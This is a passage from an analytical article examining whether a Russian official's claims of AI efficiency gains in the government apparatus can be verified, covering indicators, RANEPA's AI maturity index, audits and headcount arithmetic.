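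Poor results from the 40 services would reflect badly on both Grigorenko's management of his staff and the policy he is urging on everyone else. Officials often evaluate tools they also promote. Britain's Government Digital Service, which promotes digital tools across government, also evaluated the Copilot trial, but it published its method, so readers can find the weaknesses. Grigorenko has given outsiders no method to examine.

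### What a manager can see

Grigorenko's view is still worth taking seriously because he sees the work up close. He says he tests the services himself, and one of them writes up the meetings in his office. An auditor who finds that a file arrived late can't easily tell whether the software or a slow ministry caused the delay, but the people who handled the file usually can.

He also has a strong motive to find out what fails. His staff prepare the prime minister's papers, and a summary that cites an overturned court decision could embarrass him in front of the whole cabinet. According to Mamrov, he warned in July that no finished service works as soon as it is delivered, which suggests that he had seen some of the problems.

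But even if he finds out about failures, he might not announce them. In July the apparatus was still extending the services, so it made sense to lower expectations. In October he was speaking at a forum where officials present their achievements. His own experience may also be unrepresentative, since staff probably check the minutes of his meetings more carefully than anyone else's. For the other units, he relies on reports from subordinates who know he insisted on having the microphone.

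### The digital ministry's new powers

For a while it seemed that the digital ministry might also evaluate the results. According to Российская газета, a July draft would have let it coordinate AI in public administration and propose ways to assess the technology's effectiveness. On 3 November, CNews reported that the cabinet would soon consider having the ministry coordinate all measures to introduce AI.

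The government did give the ministry new powers in Decree No. 1461, but they look narrower. ComNews, a Russian telecoms and IT news site, reported on 10 November that the ministry will analyse the development of large foundation models, propose rules and incentives for them, and give state and local bodies guidance on using them. The report doesn't mention the coordinating role or the assessment of effectiveness. The powers ComNews describes let the ministry advise the apparatus but not demand figures from it.

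Nikita Vekesser, head of AI products at the software company Orion Soft, told ComNews that common criteria for quality, security and running costs would help state bodies compare tools. If the ministry wrote such criteria, the apparatus could apply them to its own services and publish the results. But the ministry would not be fully independent, because Shadaev sits on the subcommittee that Grigorenko heads.

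### Nearly 200 targets, then more than 170

The government has announced AI targets several times in 2026, with different totals.

| Announced | Period covered | Sectors | Indicators | Responsible bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 2026 | 13 | Nearly 200 | 20 |
| July | Not stated | 19 | Not stated | Not stated |
| September | 2027–2030 | 16 | More than 170 | 32 |

The 2026 targets already have a system of checks, which Grigorenko described to a State Council commission on 24 June. According to IIS (2026), a Russian institute for the development of the information society, agencies enter their progress in a federal database for coordinating state IT projects. The government's Analytical Center and a centre of expertise on information systems then verify the entries. This is better than accepting agencies' own reports, but the Analytical Center belongs to the government whose progress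 it checks.

The apparatus probably isn't part of this system. The targets apply to 20 "federal executive bodies", a Russian legal category for ministries, services and agencies, whereas the apparatus is the cabinet's support staff. If so, Grigorenko's office would not have to enter supporting data for others to verify, as a ministry making the same claim might.

In July he said that indicators were ready for 19 sectors, including public administration, and that more than 350 organisations were discussing them. By September the indicators covered 16 sectors. Российская газета doesn't explain the difference, and officials may have merged some sectors. The September indicators are for a national plan that Putin had ordered.

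The efficiency claim came before the government had adopted the plan that is supposed to define what counts as an effect. CNews published the claim on 7 October. The next day, Grigorenko told Vesti that he expected the government to adopt the plan within a month, but Парламентская газета reported that it was still a draft on 24 November.

### Do the indicators measure results or adoption?

An adoption indicator measures how widely an office uses AI, such as how many employees have access to it. A result indicator measures what changed, such as the hours a document takes or the share of meeting minutes that need correcting. "Forty services" is an adoption figure, while "double-digit growth" is a result. An office can easily use AI widely and see little change in its results.

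The July and September announcements gave totals and general aims but did not list the individual indicators for public administration. Officials' descriptions suggest a mixture of both types. In July Grigorenko said the emphasis was on real effects, namely higher profit and revenue and lower costs. These are results, but only lower costs could apply to a government office, which earns no profit or revenue, and saving hours does not by itself lower costs.

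In September his office added further indicators for whole sectors and the economy, which track the AI market's growth and the technology's spread and so mainly measure adoption. In October he said that each of the plan's roughly 170 measures has a unit of measurement for every year, covering both the work to be done and its expected effect. The November draft's aims include less time per task and lower administrative costs. Time per task would be the best measure for the apparatus, provided someone also records errors.

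Grigorenko argued in September that the plan lets the state stop counting AI projects and start judging their real effect. Several specialists whom ComNews interviewed for *В тумане метрик* ("In a fog of metrics", 2026) doubted that this would happen in practice. Mikhail Khulapov, who manages partnerships at an AI developer, cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. He said a state agency is more tempted to meet a target only on paper than a private company, which risks its own money and closes unprofitable projects however good they look in a report.

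Khulapov wanted the state to measure time, labour input, errors, direct savings and the cost of each completed task, such as processing a document or resolving a citizen's complaint. Vyacheslav Degtyarev, of the IT company K2 NeuroTech, warned that organisations may learn to write correct reports without changing how they work. Another specialist said that an agency rushing to report success may connect an outside model to its internal databases and create a new way for data to leak.

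The economist Vladimir Abramov was more positive. He argued that with indicators, the state can manage AI adoption as a project, and that a single monitoring system makes sectors and regions comparable. His view is partly compatible with the critics', since a uniform system is useful if it measures the right things but could lead all 32 agencies to work toward the wrong targets if it doesn't. ComNews published the article on 2 October, a few days before Grigorenko made his claim, so the criticism concerns the national indicators and not what he said.

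### Grigorenko's own test

Grigorenko has set a stricter standard for others. At the November 2025 forum, Stanislav Bliznyuk, the head of T-Bank, asked for AI to get the kind of state support that the IT sector gets. Grigorenko replied that companies must first learn to put a monetary value on AI's results, because otherwise it is "impossible to choose", according to the newspaper account that Ференец cites. Ференец describes Grigorenko as the official who in practice sets funding priorities within the "data economy" project.

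Mishustin then continued the discussion behind closed doors. The participants concluded that AI in public administration couldn't proceed until somebody answered the questions "why?" and "how do we assess the result?", since the state couldn't afford to spend money "chasing hype". Ferenets doesn't attribute that conclusion to Grigorenko, but Grigorenko had told Bliznyuk something similar.

T-Bank did give an answer. Its AI director, Viktor Tarnavsky, said at a conference later that month that AI in the bank's operations was worth tens of billions of roubles a year. The bank is also estimating its own success, but its estimate is in roubles, so its owners can compare it with what the bank spent.

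The apparatus began its AI pilot at about the time of that forum. Its head was asking others to report results in money, so it had good reason to record its own starting point and costs. A year later he described the benefit as "double digits" and "several times over", but gave no sum in roubles. Valuing a well-checked decree in money is much harder than valuing a bank's operations, but figures for the hours saved and the price of the services would have been a start.

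### RANEPA's index

*Индекс зрелости искусственного интеллекта* (2024), from RANEPA, the presidential academy that trains Russian officials, scores federal bodies from 0 to 100 for their AI "maturity". The 52 bodies that took part averaged 26.36. The tax service and the labour inspectorate scored highest, with 89 each, while 32 bodies were in the lowest group, which RANEPA labels as not understanding the need for AI. Seven more bodies, including Rosstat, the national statistics agency, did not fill in the questionnaire.

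The index scores how widely a body uses AI separately from the effects of that use, with 20 points for each. The table shows the share of bodies that gave each answer for three kinds of work.

| | Core work | Supporting work | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not use AI | 40% | 65% | 75% |
| No effect | 52% | 70% | 74% |
| Effect under 25% | 21% | 12% | 10% |
| Effect of 25% to 100% | 15% | 8% | 8% |
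| Effect of 100% or more | 12% | 10% | 8% |

Most of the 52% of bodies with no effect from AI in core work weren't using it there. Of the 60% that did use it in core work, about four in five reported an effect, as did practically all of those using it in management. Russian agencies therefore report double-digit gains fairly often, and Grigorenko's claim isn't unusual by that standard.

The standard is lenient, though, because a body goes into a category if "at least one" of its effects is that large. An agency that halved the time for one procedure and gained nothing on nine others would count as having an effect of 25% to 100%. Grigorenko's "double digits" would cover most of two of these categories.

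RANEPA checked the supporting documents that agencies submitted and returned incomplete forms. It also visited six of the higher-scoring bodies for interviews. This check is more thorough than any the public has for the apparatus. But documents can more easily show that a system exists than that it saved a quarter of staff time. RANEPA is also a state institution. It agreed its method with the digital ministry and sent the ministry its report for approval.

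According to the index, about 64% of bodies had no procedure for verifying that their AI systems work correctly. Only 40% didn't use AI in core work, so at least 24% appear to have used it there without such a procedure.

The apparatus isn't among the 59 bodies that RANEPA lists, so the index can't confirm or contradict Grigorenko's claim. RANEPA could ask the apparatus the same questions, preferably counting all of its services instead of only the best one. In 2024 the 52 bodies together reported 110 AI systems, 90 of them in use. The apparatus alone now has 40 services, although it may count them differently.

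### Auditors and journalists

The Accounts Chamber, Russia's federal audit office, would be a more independent judge than any of these bodies because it answers to parliament, not the cabinet. It examines how state bodies spend federal money and what they get for it. To test Grigorenko's claim, its auditors would need the contracts for the 40 services, records of working time from before and after the pilot, and a sample of finished documents to check for mistakes. If the apparatus did not record working time in 2025, auditors could not reconstruct it accurately now, and the audit would cover mostly costs and errors.

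Journalists have less access and, in many cases, less freedom. The state owns Vesti, RT and the news agency RIA Novosti, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta is the government's newspaper. These outlets supplied much of the coverage of AI in the apparatus and mainly repeated what Grigorenko or his press service said. When the press service declared the pilot a success in June, RT relayed the announcement from RIA Novosti without an outside opinion. The specialist press asks harder questions, as ComNews did about the indicators, but outside specialists can only criticise a published method.

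### Why saved hours need not cut posts

In the invented unit of 15 officials, AI reduces the weekly work from 600 hours to 520, which 13 people could do in 40-hour weeks. The saving equals two full-time posts, but it is spread across all 15 officials, who each gain five hours and 20 minutes. To remove two posts, the head of the unit would have to divide those two people's remaining work among the others. That is hard if one of the two is the only person who understands customs law, or if the unit needs all 15 in the weeks when the budget goes through.

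Grigorenko has given a simpler reason. When Vesti asked what he would do if AI took over his routine tasks, he said he would move on to another task, because there are so many that he doesn't know how much AI it would take to free up any time (Vesti, 24 September). Many senior officials would probably agree. The answer is also convenient for a manager, because it means he never has to give up staff, however large the gain.

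Finance Minister Anton Siluanov has different interests, since he has to find the money for salaries. On 22 October he said that AI could lead to fewer public sector employees and that his ministry was already using it, the news site Life.ru reported. The ministry had scored only 16 out of 100 in RANEPA's index two years earlier. A week after Siluanov's remarks, Vladislav Davankov, a deputy speaker of the Duma, went much further, telling Vesti that Russia could already cut the number of officials by a third and give their routine work to AI.

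For two thirds of the staff to do the same work, each would have to produce 50% more per hour. That is within the double-digit range but far above most results from other governments. A 10% gain would allow a cut of only about 9%, even if managers turned every saved hour into a removed post. Davankov would therefore need a gain near the middle of Grigorenko's range or higher across the whole civil service.

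Managers get credit for announcing a large gain in public, but under these proposals they may lose posts if they report the same gain to the finance ministry. If Grigorenko gave Siluanov an exact percentage for the apparatus, it would be more believable than one announced at a forum, because he could lose staff as a result.

### Budgets, documents and processing times

In October, Grigorenko gave Vesti no figures for the apparatus's headcount, spending, document volumes or processing times. Each would be a different kind of evidence, and none alone would confirm or refute the claim.

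Spending is likely to rise before any savings appear, so a larger budget for the apparatus would not disprove the claim. The state already spends tens of billions of roubles on introducing AI, according to CNews, and on 8 October Grigorenko said officials were drawing up budgets for the national plan. If the invented unit removed two of its 15 posts, it would save about 13% of its pay bill, minus the price of the software and servers. If it kept everyone, its budget would rise by the full price of the AI, even though the unit had become more productive.

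Headcount has a similar weakness. It could stay the same despite a real gain, or fall because of a hiring freeze unrelated to AI. Document volumes depend on how many drafts ministries send, and the newly elected Duma may make the year busy or quiet.

Processing times would be the most useful of the four. The electronic document system presumably records them already, and they bear directly on Grigorenko's statement that decisions come several times faster. If the median draft decree took 12 days in September 2025 and four in September 2026, he could publish those two numbers without revealing anything secret. They would not separate the effect of AI from that of the paperwork reform he also leads, but they would show that decrees were moving faster. The apparatus could also publish processing times for each unit, with the date the unit received its AI services.

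### Will AI replace officials?

Grigorenko and Putin have described the future of office jobs differently. In April Grigorenko called AI a helper that will not replace people. According to RIA Novosti, Putin told a Sber conference on 26 November that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, were already replacing junior staff in several fields and would replace mid-level staff in the foreseeable future. Earlier in the year he had said only that this might happen.

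The two men differ partly because they were talking about different things. Putin was describing the whole economy, and he said on the same day that AI could help with Russia's shortage of workers, according to the news site Lenta.ru. When labour is short, software can take over a junior job without putting anyone out of work, because the person who would have done it is employed elsewhere. Putin also expects demand for people who can manage teams of AI agents. Grigorenko similarly told Vesti in September that AI changes professions, and that employees now have to know it to be competent in some processes.

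Grigorenko's promise that AI "will not replace people" and Putin's statement that it is "already replacing junior staff" can't both be true of the same office. The apparatus's AI services do work that junior staff traditionally do, such as taking minutes and collecting court decisions. But managers could keep the promise to current employees and still replace junior staff with AI by not hiring new juniors when the present ones leave or are promoted. Headcount would then fall over years, and the first sign would be fewer advertised junior vacancies. The apparatus would also lose the usual way of training its senior staff, who learned to spot a bad summary by writing summaries themselves.
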